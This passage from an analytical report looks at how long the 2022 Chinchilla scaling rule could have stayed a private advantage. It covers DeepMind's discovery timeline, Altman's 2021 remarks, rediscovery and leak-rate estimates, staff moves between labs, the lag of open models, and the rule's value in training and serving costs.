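A careful reader would have had to weigh all this against a study that seemed to confirm the 2020 rule. That study, led by Tom Henighan and also published in 2020, found nearly the same exponent for images, video and other data as for text. In *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, an interview for the podcast The Inside View recorded shortly after DeepMind's publication, Caballero, then a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila, still described that agreement as a major result that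 nobody could explain. The agreement probably made the 2020 rule look like a law of nature. But it was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because Henighan's study shared some of the original study's faulty settings.

These warnings were reasons to run a sweep, but none of them included a better model size. A sweep with OpenAI's settings would have confirmed the old rule.

### When DeepMind had the result

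The main text of DeepMind's paper gives no dates for its experiments or for Chinchilla's training, but the latest date DeepMind could have found the rule can be estimated from the work that had to follow. DeepMind had to finish most of its sweep before choosing Chinchilla's size, then train the model, test it on more than a hundred tasks and write the paper. Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP would take about four weeks on 2,000 chips like Nvidia's A100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed, or eight weeks on 1,000. This is only a rough guide, because DeepMind used Google's own chips. If testing and writing took another month, DeepMind probably had the rule by the end of 2021.

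DeepMind may have known the rule long before publishing it. In The Inside View, Caballero claimed that DeepMind had finished training both Gopher and Chinchilla a year before it published them. He named no source and didn't know why it had waited. The claim is credible for Gopher. Other accounts from the time put the end of its training in December 2020, and Rae and colleagues date their training dataset to November 2020, so DeepMind could have trained Gopher that winter and published it a year later.

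The claim is harder to believe for Chinchilla. It would mean that within three or four months of finishing Gopher, DeepMind had trained over 400 smaller models, found the error and trained a second model with the same amount of compute. A study that DeepMind published in early 2022 is also evidence against the claim. In it, Aidan Clark, who also co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and colleagues examined how mixture-of-experts models scale. They trained all their models on the same number of tokens, the practice that Hoffmann and colleagues criticized a few weeks later. A team that had known the 2022 rule for a year would probably have designed the study differently, unless the study was itself a year old.

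DeepMind therefore kept the rule to itself, intentionally or not, for roughly three months to a year, and no other lab announced it in that time. The delay in announcing Gopher also shows that a major lab could keep a model larger than GPT-3 out of public view for about a year, at a time when companies still published most of their language models.

### What OpenAI may have known in September 2021

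The best evidence that another lab had found some of the correction comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) announced a question-and-answer session with him for 5 September 2021. About 250 people attended, many of them from LessWrong, an online forum whose users have a strong interest in AI. Nobody is known to have recorded the session. One participant posted notes on the forum but later removed them at the request of Altman, who had wanted the conversation to be more off the record. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI* is based on those notes and preserves their main points.

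According to the report, Altman said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. He expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular uses). He also thought people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters.

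#### How reliable the report is

Participants argued about the notes soon after they appeared. One complained that they badly misrepresented Altman by leaving out the questions he was answering and most of his hedging, and that some points were wrong. The note-taker replied that the notes had included a warning that they were incomplete and not word for word. The remark about size and compute still seems fairly reliable, since another participant independently remembered Altman saying that GPT-4 would be about the same size and use much more compute.

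A stronger version of the claim rested on one person's recollection that Altman had implied OpenAI was just training a model like GPT-3 for much longer, which would have been close to the 2022 rule. When challenged, this person could no longer say whether Altman had said it or whether it was an inference. The challenger was well informed but rejected the correct interpretation because long training went against OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws.

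Other accounts of OpenAI's plans differed widely. A few weeks earlier, the head of the chip company Cerebras had told *Wired* that, based on a conversation with OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have 100 trillion parameters. Altman rejected that figure at the session. According to The Decoder, he also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the model OpenAI released in March 2023 accepted images as well. Even an accurate report of his remarks therefore describes a plan that later changed. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size at release.

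#### The argument that OpenAI had found the rule

After DeepMind's publication, people went back to these remarks. Caballero mentioned that someone in an online chat group had pointed out that Altman had said the same thing six months earlier, without putting it in a paper. Caballero agreed, because using much more compute without a much larger model amounts to training on more text. A longer version of the argument appeared on LessWrong in April 2022. According to it, OpenAI had very likely realized that something was wrong with its scaling laws, because for a year nobody had gone far beyond GPT-3's size, and OpenAI had spent its compute on improving its models for commercial use instead of following its own rule to larger ones.

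With ten times GPT-3's compute, a model of GPT-3's size would train on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter, which is close to the 2022 rule. A model twice that size would train on about 4 tokens per parameter. Scaling up GPT-3 by the 2020 exponents would give a model with 960 billion parameters, more than five times GPT-3's size, which doesn't fit Altman's description of "not much larger". If Altman had a tenfold increase in compute in mind and meant ordinary training, OpenAI had already abandoned the 2020 rule.

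If Altman meant three times GPT-3's compute, though, his remarks fit the old rule quite well. The 2020 exponent gives a best size of about 390 billion parameters. OpenAI's 2020 paper estimated that a model 0.6 times the best size could be trained with only 20 per cent more compute, and it recommended smaller models where the cost of running them mattered. A model of that size would have about 230 billion parameters, only a third more than GPT-3. The notes don't record how much compute Altman meant.

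There are other innocent explanations:

- OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and to Codex, its programming model, so it had a good reason to limit running costs whatever the best split of training compute.
- Some of the extra compute could have gone to fine-tuning, longer inputs, or letting a model work longer on difficult questions. One participant remembered Altman discussing that last possibility.
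- Very large models were hard to split across thousands of chips, and their training was often unstable.

The April 2022 argument also had weak premises. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google did build models about three times the size of GPT-3. Its proposed cause, that OpenAI had noticed the effect of the AdamW optimizer, doesn't match the causes later experiments found.

By September 2021, OpenAI had probably decided not to make its next model as large as the 2020 rule advised. There is much less evidence that it had a replacement rule, in which parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The difference matters a great deal competitively, because a company that limited model size for commercial reasons would get only part of the gain and might not know it had gained anything.

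Caballero said people at Google had told him of unpublished language models far larger than GPT-3. If that is true, it suggests that Google's researchers were still following the 2020 rule in private, since a lab that knew the correction would have had little reason to build such models.

### How quickly others used the rule after publication

Learning the rule from DeepMind's paper took days. Detailed explanations were circulating online within about a week. Using it took most of a year.

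The next two well-known models came too soon to benefit from DeepMind's paper. Google published PaLM within days of it. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast of GPT-4's abilities, attributes the sizes of PaLM, GPT-3 and Nvidia's Megatron models to the 2020 rule. BigScience began training BLOOM in March 2022, the month DeepMind published. It had already fixed the size at 176 billion parameters, so it could change only the length of training. In response to the new result, it added about 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion. The 2022 rule would have called for about 3.5 trillion for a model of that size.

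MosaicML used the new rule to plan a model in September 2022 and released MPT-30B in June 2023, 15 months after DeepMind's paper. Meta was faster, releasing LLaMA 11 months after the paper. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 2,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would take about 25 days to train the largest LLaMA model. Even with the smaller models included, training took less than half of the 11 months. The rest must have gone on other work, such as collecting and filtering text, testing designs, waiting for chips and writing the LLaMA paper, or on projects Meta had to finish first.

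The supply of text was a particular worry. In the interview, Caballero estimated that the most capable organization could collect 500 billion tokens, pessimistically, or 10 trillion, optimistically. With 500 billion, a lab would have had to go through its text almost three times to train Chinchilla. The pessimistic estimate proved too low less than a year later, when Meta released LLaMA, which it had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, all from public sources.

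In May 2023 Google reported the first prominent check of the rule by another large developer. For PaLM 2, its researchers ran their own sweep with four compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, the largest about three times DeepMind's largest, and also found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. This was a confirmation rather than a rediscovery, because Google's researchers already knew the rule. The move from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule was also one reason leading models later shrank, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

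The time a rival needs to release a model adds to the time it needs to rediscover the rule. If a rival found the rule 18 months after the holder and then needed 11 months to release a model based on it, the holder would have nearly two and a half years without an equivalent competitor, assuming that its own first model was ready at the start and the rival did not catch up by spending more. In an emergency, a rival that already had a trillion tokens of clean text and 2,000 available chips could have had a model sooner, in two or three months.

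### An estimate of the rediscovery rate

The record allows a rough estimate of how long the secret would have lasted without a leak. If about seven labs had the compute, staff and motive to find the rule during the 2.2 years from January 2020 to March 2022, they had about 15 lab-years in total. There was one known discovery in that time, so the estimated rate is 1/15 per lab per year.

If one lab holds the secret and ten rivals would each find it at an average rate of once every 15 years, the average wait until one of them does is 15/10, or 1.5 years. The chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−10t/15), which is 51 per cent after one year, 26 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three.

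These figures are less precise than they look because they rest on a single event. The 95 per cent interval for the discovery rate runs from 0.0017 to 0.25 per lab-year. At the lowest rate, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of a discovery within 15 lab-years, and at the highest, a 2.5 per cent chance of going that long without one. For ten rivals, the average wait would be between 5 months and 59 years.

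| Assumption | Average wait for the next discovery |
|---|---|
| One discovery in 15 lab-years, ten independent rivals | 1.5 years |
| The same, but OpenAI had also found the rule | 9 months |
| One discovery, but the ten rivals are so alike that they count as three | 5 years |
| Highest rate in the 95 per cent interval, ten independent rivals | 5 months |
| Lowest rate in the 95 per cent interval, ten independent rivals | 59 years |

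The count of lab-years also depends on judgement. AI21 Labs, for example, was not training models of this size in early 2020, and Google had several teams that might count separately. If only four labs were serious candidates, there would be about 9 lab-years, and the average wait for ten rivals would fall to about 10 months. The date of DeepMind's discovery matters less. If DeepMind found the rule in early 2021, the other six labs still went another year without announcing it, so the total stays near 14 lab-years.

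The rate of rediscovery almost certainly varied over time. In early 2020 few labs were planning a model anywhere near GPT-3's size, so few had reason to check the 2020 rule. By 2022 a training run cost millions of dollars, and the waste from following the rule grew with compute. Both changes would make rediscovery more likely after March 2022 than it had been, on average, over the previous two years. Rediscovery would also be more likely if the holder's models were visibly better than their compute could explain.

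The estimate should also be lower because the lab that finds something first is likely to have been well placed to find it. Once that lab holds the secret, the remaining rivals are on average less likely to find it than the original seven were. DeepMind, for example, had an unusually large group working on scaling, a collection of over 2 trillion tokens, and enough spare compute for hundreds of test runs.

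The labs also read the same papers, copied the same settings and cited the same rule, so a shared mistake could hold all of them back at once. The Henighan study probably had this effect by making a further check seem pointless. Equally, one good hint could lead several labs to start sweeps in the same month. Ten such labs therefore give less protection against a long shared error than ten independent ones would, and the secret is more likely to last either a very short time or a very long one than the simple formula implies.

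The largest gap in the record is unannounced discoveries. A lab that found the rule in 2021 and kept it secret looks the same in the record as one that never found it, especially if it also stopped publishing its model sizes. If DeepMind had not published its finding, the public record to March 2022 would contain no discovery, and the same method would give an estimated rate of zero. One hidden discovery would shorten the expected wait to 9 months, and two would shorten it to 6 months. A hidden discovery would also shorten the advantage of a lab already keeping the rule secret, without that lab knowing, because its rival would have just as much reason to keep the secret.

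## Studies of how private methods spread between labs

The estimate that rivals would take about 1.5 years to rediscover the rule assumes that nobody leaked it, but a leak could have reached them sooner. In a 1985 survey of American companies, details of a new product or process usually reached rivals within about a year. According to one unconfirmed claim, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the 2022 rule before DeepMind published it. Later studies compare released models, so they show how fast developers catch up with each other, but not how long any single method stayed private.

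### Staff moves

The 2022 rule fits in one sentence, so a researcher can take it to a new job without any documents or code. Even a researcher who intends to keep it confidential could reveal it by objecting to the new employer's plan for a 500-billion-parameter model.

Several people who knew the rule changed jobs. Jack Rae, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, announced in July 2022, about four months after DeepMind published it, that he was joining OpenAI, according to IQ.wiki's *Jack Rae*. He had led the research on Gopher, and later helped lead the training of Google's Gemini models before moving to Meta, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*. Arthur Mensch, one of the paper's lead authors, co-founded Mistral AI, a French competitor that had released a language model by September 2023, 18 months after the paper. Earlier, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led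 the work on the 2020 rule at OpenAI, helped found Anthropic in 2021.

When Rae and Mensch left DeepMind, the rule was already public, so they took no secret with them. If it had been private, DeepMind would have tried harder to keep them, and rivals would have had another reason to hire them. But if Rae had still left on the same date, then after only four months of secrecy OpenAI would have had an employee who knew the rule.

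Moves like these have since become routine. Barret Zoph went from Google to OpenAI, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned briefly to OpenAI and then rejoined Google. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* describes the leading labs as largely staffed by the same few hundred people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, although Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his company's team. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 97 per cent a year. At that rate, about half the staff have been there for less than a year. Competition for researchers was less intense in 2022, so these figures probably overstate the risk then.

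The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to take it to a rival. Suppose 25 people know the rule, slightly more than the number of authors on DeepMind's paper, and each has a 4 per cent chance per year of moving to a rival and passing it on. That gives an average of one leak a year. With 100 people the average wait falls to three months, and with five it rises to five years. The 4 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. But it would be hard to limit the knowledge to five people, because the engineers who run the training see the model's size, the people who prepare the text know how much of it there is, and anyone with both numbers could work out most of the rule.

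### What people at rival labs may have known

Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. The post appeared in 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It gives the views of Buck Shlegeris, who often talks to researchers at the leading labs, so the claim is more credible than an anonymous rumour. But the post gives no source or date for the claim and was written about four years after the event. "People at" a company could also mean a whole team with its own results or one person who had heard something.

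If OpenAI and Anthropic each found the rule independently, the expected wait for another discovery falls from 1.5 years to six months. If they heard it from someone at DeepMind, it leaked within about a year, since DeepMind probably had it for three months to a year before publishing. Either way, a lab trying to keep the rule secret would have had less time than the public record suggests.

Some evidence suggests that the rule did not spread easily. Google's PaLM team belonged to the same parent company as DeepMind, yet it trained its model on far too little text. Either the team didn't hear about the rule, heard too late to change the plan, or didn't believe it. A rumour that contradicted OpenAI's published formula would have been easy to dismiss, and one well-informed participant in the 2021 discussion of Altman's remarks did dismiss one.

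Shlegeris also tried to estimate how much more insiders know in general. He guessed that seeing 2.5 months into the future would be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company, which was close to the median answer of the company staff he had asked. His estimate concerns information that helps to make AI safe, and he considers algorithms the least important part of that information. He is also unusually well connected for an outsider. He often learns about one company from friends at another, and researchers sometimes tell him things that sound like important commercial secrets.

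The average is only 2.5 months because most of what insiders know becomes public quickly or doesn't matter, but some secrets last much longer. Buck and Anders list several exceptions. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders also count the Chinchilla scaling laws as an exception, and suggest that companies now have fewer secrets of that importance.

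Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train reasoning models like o1. A lab that overestimates its competitors' knowledge may not guard a secret properly, or may publish it because it thinks this gives little away. In early 2022, DeepMind could also have overestimated or underestimated what its rivals knew.

### Hints from a product

A rival can also learn something from using the holder's product. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run and faster, so a service that matched the best models at a much lower price or noticeably higher speed would suggest that its developer was getting the same quality from fewer parameters.

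A rival that has estimated a model's size, N, can work out the scaling rule if it can also guess the training compute, C. The formula C = 6ND gives the number of tokens, D, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is C/(6N²). Because N is squared, errors in the estimated size have a large effect. A rival that thought Chinchilla was twice its real size would calculate 5 tokens per parameter instead of 20. But 5 is still about three times GPT-3's ratio, so even this poor estimate would suggest training on more tokens per parameter.

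Estimating a model's size is the hard part, because its price includes a profit margin or a subsidy, and its speed depends on the chips, the software and how many customers share them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, needed parameter and token counts for large closed models and knew of only one source, a website of outside estimates that they describe as very uncertain. A lab with the secret scaling law could make its model's size even harder to estimate by charging the same as its rivals, which would also let it keep the saving in running costs as profit and attract less attention.

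### How fast secrets leak in other industries

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

For most products, a rival that learns of the decision still has to work out the technology. For the 2022 rule, learning of the decision is almost the same as learning the technology, because the choice of a model's size and amount of text reveals the method, so both of Mansfield's figures are relevant.

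A leak and a rediscovery are separate ways to lose the secret, so their rates add. With one leak a year and two rediscoveries every three years, the secret lasts 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.6 years on average, or about seven months. With one leak every 18 months and the same rediscovery rate, it lasts nine months on average. These figures assume that both rates are constant and that AI labs in 2022 were like American firms in the early 1980s.

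The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. One person can explain the 2022 rule to another in a conversation, while a manufacturing process may involve drawings, special equipment and suppliers. AI researchers also had a strong habit of publishing and discussing their work. On the other hand, a competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but it can't see the parameters of a model it uses over the internet. The survey figures are averages across many technologies, so some secrets could have leaked in weeks and others could have lasted for years.

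Using a method takes longer than learning about it. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan measured the spread of ideas by citations and found much longer delays, typically 3.3 years between firms for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after a firm has read the work, built on it and written up its own results. The cited science was also public from the start, so the lag doesn't measure the effect of secrecy. AI labs were much quicker in this case. Meta released LLaMA 11 months after DeepMind's paper.

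### How GPT-3's methods spread

The closest comparison in AI is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models and consulted about 30 experts.

Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first deliberate and successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier concludes that the main obstacle for most developers was compute, followed by engineering expertise. Google and DeepMind already had both, and he thinks they hadn't built such a model earlier because they didn't realize how useful it would be or how predictably models improved with scale. They built their own after learning this from GPT-3.

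Labs with plenty of compute and expertise were in the same position with the 2022 scaling rule. They lacked only the idea, so the seven months to Gopher are a better guide to how fast they could respond than the 23 months to OPT-175B. But the seven months also reflect DeepMind's earlier work on large models.

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published, another developer would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. This is a judgement based on the case studies, not a statistical estimate. The 2022 rule should have taken longer to find, because finding the mistake in the 2020 rule required a carefully designed sweep, whereas any lab that kept building larger models would have noticed that they improved. No lab announced a correction for 26 months, eight months beyond the upper end of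 Cottier's interval for the easier discovery.

All the developers in his study published their training process, model design and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing every hyperparameter saves 8 per cent of the total compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent. EleutherAI, an independent research group, copied GPT-3's hyperparameters for its own model, which probably saved it about a month.

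This openness also helped the mistake spread. A lab that starts from GPT-3's published recipe has less reason to question its 300 billion training tokens. If OpenAI had kept the recipe private, its rivals would have had to run more experiments, and one of them might have found the right split between model size and training data sooner. For the same reason, a lab that hides the 2022 rule could gain if its rivals keep following the wrong rule that was already published.

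Labs also withheld results temporarily. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine, and he thinks both delays probably slowed others down significantly. He left leaks and espionage out of the study because they didn't seem to have played a part so far. Labs had little reason to steal results when almost everything was public within a year. His cases therefore can't show how long a lab could protect a method that its rivals were trying to get.

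### What differences between developers show

Mertens and his co-authors, at MIT, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

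Here y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute, 6ND. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how much better one company's models are than others with the same compute and release period. A secret scaling rule would appear in the developer term, because a lab with a better split between N and D gets a higher score from the same C.

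The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the left-hand side, the log-odds of a correct answer, by 0.79. Dividing any other term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent factor in compute. Microsoft's developer term, for example, is 1.41, which is equivalent to about 60 times the compute. The next table gives this factor for several companies, compared with a group of small developers. The ranges were calculated for this report from the study's standard errors and treat β as exact.

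| Developer | Compute factor | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |

A secret equivalent to tripling a company's compute would add 0.38 to its developer term. The standard error of OpenAI's term is 0.69, so the study couldn't detect an advantage at OpenAI as large as the 2022 rule's. Anthropic's term is almost as uncertain.

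Even the precise estimates don't isolate the effect of any one method, because Mertens and colleagues include fine-tuning, high-quality data, engineering skill and the use of "teacher" models (larger models whose output helps to train smaller ones) in the developer term. Microsoft's small Phi models, for instance, learned partly from text that larger models had written, and 6ND leaves out the compute that went into those larger models. The factor of 60 may therefore come more from copying better models than from a private training rule. Efficiency also varies widely within companies, and after allowing for the developer and the period, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

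The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The team got this figure by taking the best model from each of the first and last periods and dividing its predicted score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the score for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. From the first model to the second, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7 and the developer term added only 0.3, while factors specific to each model subtracted 1.3.

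These percentages are based on two models, and GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate. The team found much the same pattern after removing all such estimates, however. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores, and the developer explains about 14 per cent.

The comparison also covers a period in which the compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. A two- to fourfold gain is minor next to that growth and couldn't by itself have kept a lab ahead for two years. But rivals in the same month differ much less in compute, so a threefold gain could easily decide which of two labs with equal budgets has the better model.

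Private methods mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell by a factor of 50 during the study, and developer-specific methods contributed about as much to this fall as shared progress. The smallest model to reach that score was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and training the result to imitate it. Here too, the measured compute leaves out some of the compute needed to make the model. The 2022 rule can't explain any company's advantage in these data, because it was public before the earliest models in the sample appeared.

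### The lag of open models

The lag between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models is a more direct measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the strongest open model and found the last date when the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag was six months if they required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

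Epoch's researchers warn that four months may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. The gap also changes quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) describes the previous two months as a breakout period for open models.

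A developer can match a closed model without knowing how its rival built it. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. By Epoch's figures, Moonshot used about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may have had better methods, learned from published research, or trained on the output of closed models. Buck and Anders think that open developers do a substantial amount of training on closed models' output. A lag of a few months between two models is consistent with any of these explanations.

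A lab's method can therefore stay secret even after rivals have matched its models. A rival that matched Chinchilla in 2022 just by using more compute would still not have known the scaling law, so it would have wasted compute on its next model.

Counting a secret's life from the release of a product understates how long the lab was ahead. DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, in January 2025, four months after o1 came out. But OpenAI had been working on the method since at least November 2023, so it had been ahead for about 14 months. Likewise, counting from the publication of the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022 would leave out the time when DeepMind already had the result.

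## What the gain was worth and whether such knowledge should be guarded

Labs were increasing their training compute fast enough that a twofold gain was worth about six months and a fourfold gain about a year. At 2021 budgets, the gain saved only a few million dollars in training, and running a smaller model could save more than that within months. People disagree about whether such an advantage justifies secrecy, and the case for secrecy is stronger for newer methods that cost more to find.

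### Converting the gain into months

A rival without the rule can still match the holder by using more compute. How long that takes depends on how fast its budget grows:

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in compute).

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain is worth 12 × 0.69/1.41 = 5.9 months. Some rivals grow faster. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said spending on models was growing something like tenfold a year.

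| Gain | Rival's compute doubles each year | Grows 4.1-fold | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 19 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |

The result measures the size of the lead while the rule stays secret, not how long it will stay secret. Suppose both labs increase their compute 4.1-fold a year and the gain stays at a factor of 2. After three years of secrecy, the rival is still six months behind, because the compute budget of the lab with the secret has grown too. If the rule leaks after a week, the lead disappears as soon as the rival has trained a corrected model.

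The gain should be measured as the extra compute a rival would need to match the loss of the lab with the secret law. At Chinchilla's compute budget, a rival that scaled up GPT-3 using the 2020 exponents would have needed 2.2 times the compute according to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the loss formula, or 5.4 times according to DeepMind's published constants. Those multiples correspond to leads of 7 and 14 months.

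Labs also release large models at long intervals. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A seven-month lead might therefore determine which lab has the best model for a generation, or it might fall between two releases and make no difference to customers.

### From discovery to a rival's first corrected model

The scenario below starts when the holder finishes its sweep and learns the rule. If training and testing a model like Chinchilla takes three months, the holder's first corrected model is ready in month 3.

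In the short case, a rival gets the rule after seven months. This is the average delay if leaks occur at a rate of one a year and rivals also rediscover the rule at the rate estimated from the historical record. The rival already has enough clean text and available chips, and it trains a model in three months. In the long case, nobody leaks the rule and it stays secret for two years. Without leaks, the chance of that is about one in four at the same rediscovery rate. The rival then takes 11 months to release a model, as Meta did with LLaMA.

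| Event | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| Holder learns the rule | month 0 | month 0 |
| Holder's first corrected model | month 3 | month 3 |
| A rival learns the rule | month 7 | month 24 |
| Rival's first corrected model | month 10 | month 35 |
| Time without an equivalent competitor | 7 months | 32 months |

In the short case, the rival would have matched the holder's first model at about month 10 through growth in compute alone, because its budget would by then be 2.2 times larger. Learning the rule lets the rival match the holder's newest model as well.

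The long case is worth more than its length suggests, because the 2020 rule gets worse as budgets grow. By month 27, two years after the holder's first model, a compute budget that started at Chinchilla's level would be 17 times larger. A rival still scaling up GPT-3 by the 2020 exponents would use it to train about 2.2 trillion parameters on 760 billion tokens, while the holder would train about 310 billion parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens. According to the refit, the rival would need about six times the holder's compute to match the holder's loss, so the holder's lead would have grown from 7 months to 15.

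That is probably too high, because it assumes a rival would keep building such models for two years without asking why they cost so much to run. PaLM's developers had already used more text than the 2020 exponents imply, and a lab that did the same would not have been as far behind.

The lead closes as soon as the rival trains its first model with the corrected scaling law, because with the same budget it can then train an equally good model. The lab that had the secret keeps whatever it acquired in the meantime, such as customers, revenue and a larger collection of text.

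### The saving in training costs

A lab that knew the scaling law and only wanted to match a rival's model would have saved half the training cost with a gain of 2, or three quarters with a gain of 4. Renting enough A100 chips to train Gopher in 2021 would have cost about $5 million at $4 per chip-hour, so the lab would have saved $2.5 million to $3.8 million.

Later runs cost far more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training as the value the hardware loses during a run plus the cost of electricity. They put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, the highest of any model announced by the end of 2023. Rental prices give figures about twice as high on average, but the researchers consider those less realistic for companies that own their chips or negotiate private deals. They found that the cost of the largest runs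 had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

| Training run | Estimated cost | Saved with a gain of 2 | Saved with a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's compute, at 2021 rental prices | $5 million | $2.5 million | $3.8 million |
| GPT-4's final run | $40 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| A run at the 2027 trend | $1 billion | $500 million | $750 million |

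Nobody still follows the 2020 rule, so the last row shows only what a method with the same gain would be worth at that scale.

These figures leave out part of the value and part of the cost. A lab also uses compute for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total is between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. Hardware for the whole of development cost about $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Pay for researchers and engineers made up another 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost of the four models they studied in detail, and a better split between parameters and tokens does not reduce that pay.

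The up-front cost of hardware matters more than the cost of the run to a rival trying to catch up with compute alone. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. The run cost a twentieth of that, because the chips remain useful afterwards. A rival that needed twice the compute in the same number of weeks would have needed another $800 million of hardware. With a gain of 2, the holder of the secret law could have used half the original cluster.

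A lab with a better rule would probably keep its budget the same and train a better model. If it chooses to, the better model must be worth at least as much to it as the money it could have saved. The saving is therefore a lower bound on the rule's value to the lab, and nobody has measured how much higher the true value is.

### The saving from running a smaller model

Training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token, while running it for customers takes 2N, so processing three tokens for customers takes as much compute as training on one. A popular model soon processes more text for customers than it was trained on.

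The refit implies that a model with 41 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and saved 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in training. Because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, the smaller model would also have saved 2 × (175 − 41) billion ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP on every token it processed for customers. After about 460 billion such tokens, the saving in use would have exceeded the saving in training.

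*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) notes that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day, citing sources from 2021 and 2022. At 1 billion tokens a day, the saving from serving the smaller model would have overtaken the training saving after 15 months, and at 5 billion a day, after three months. At the same chip price and speed as before, the smaller model would have saved about $1.1 million in training and $2.4 million for each trillion tokens served. The serving figure is probably too low, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training a model.

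### What shortens the rule's useful life

The 2022 rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the cost of using the model. Sardana and colleagues added that cost. They look for the model that reaches a chosen loss with the least total compute, 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens the model will process for customers over its lifetime. With DeepMind's loss formula, the best split then satisfies

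α × A/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × β × B/D^β.

If T is zero, this is the condition behind the 2022 rule. As T grows, the best model has fewer parameters and is trained on more text.

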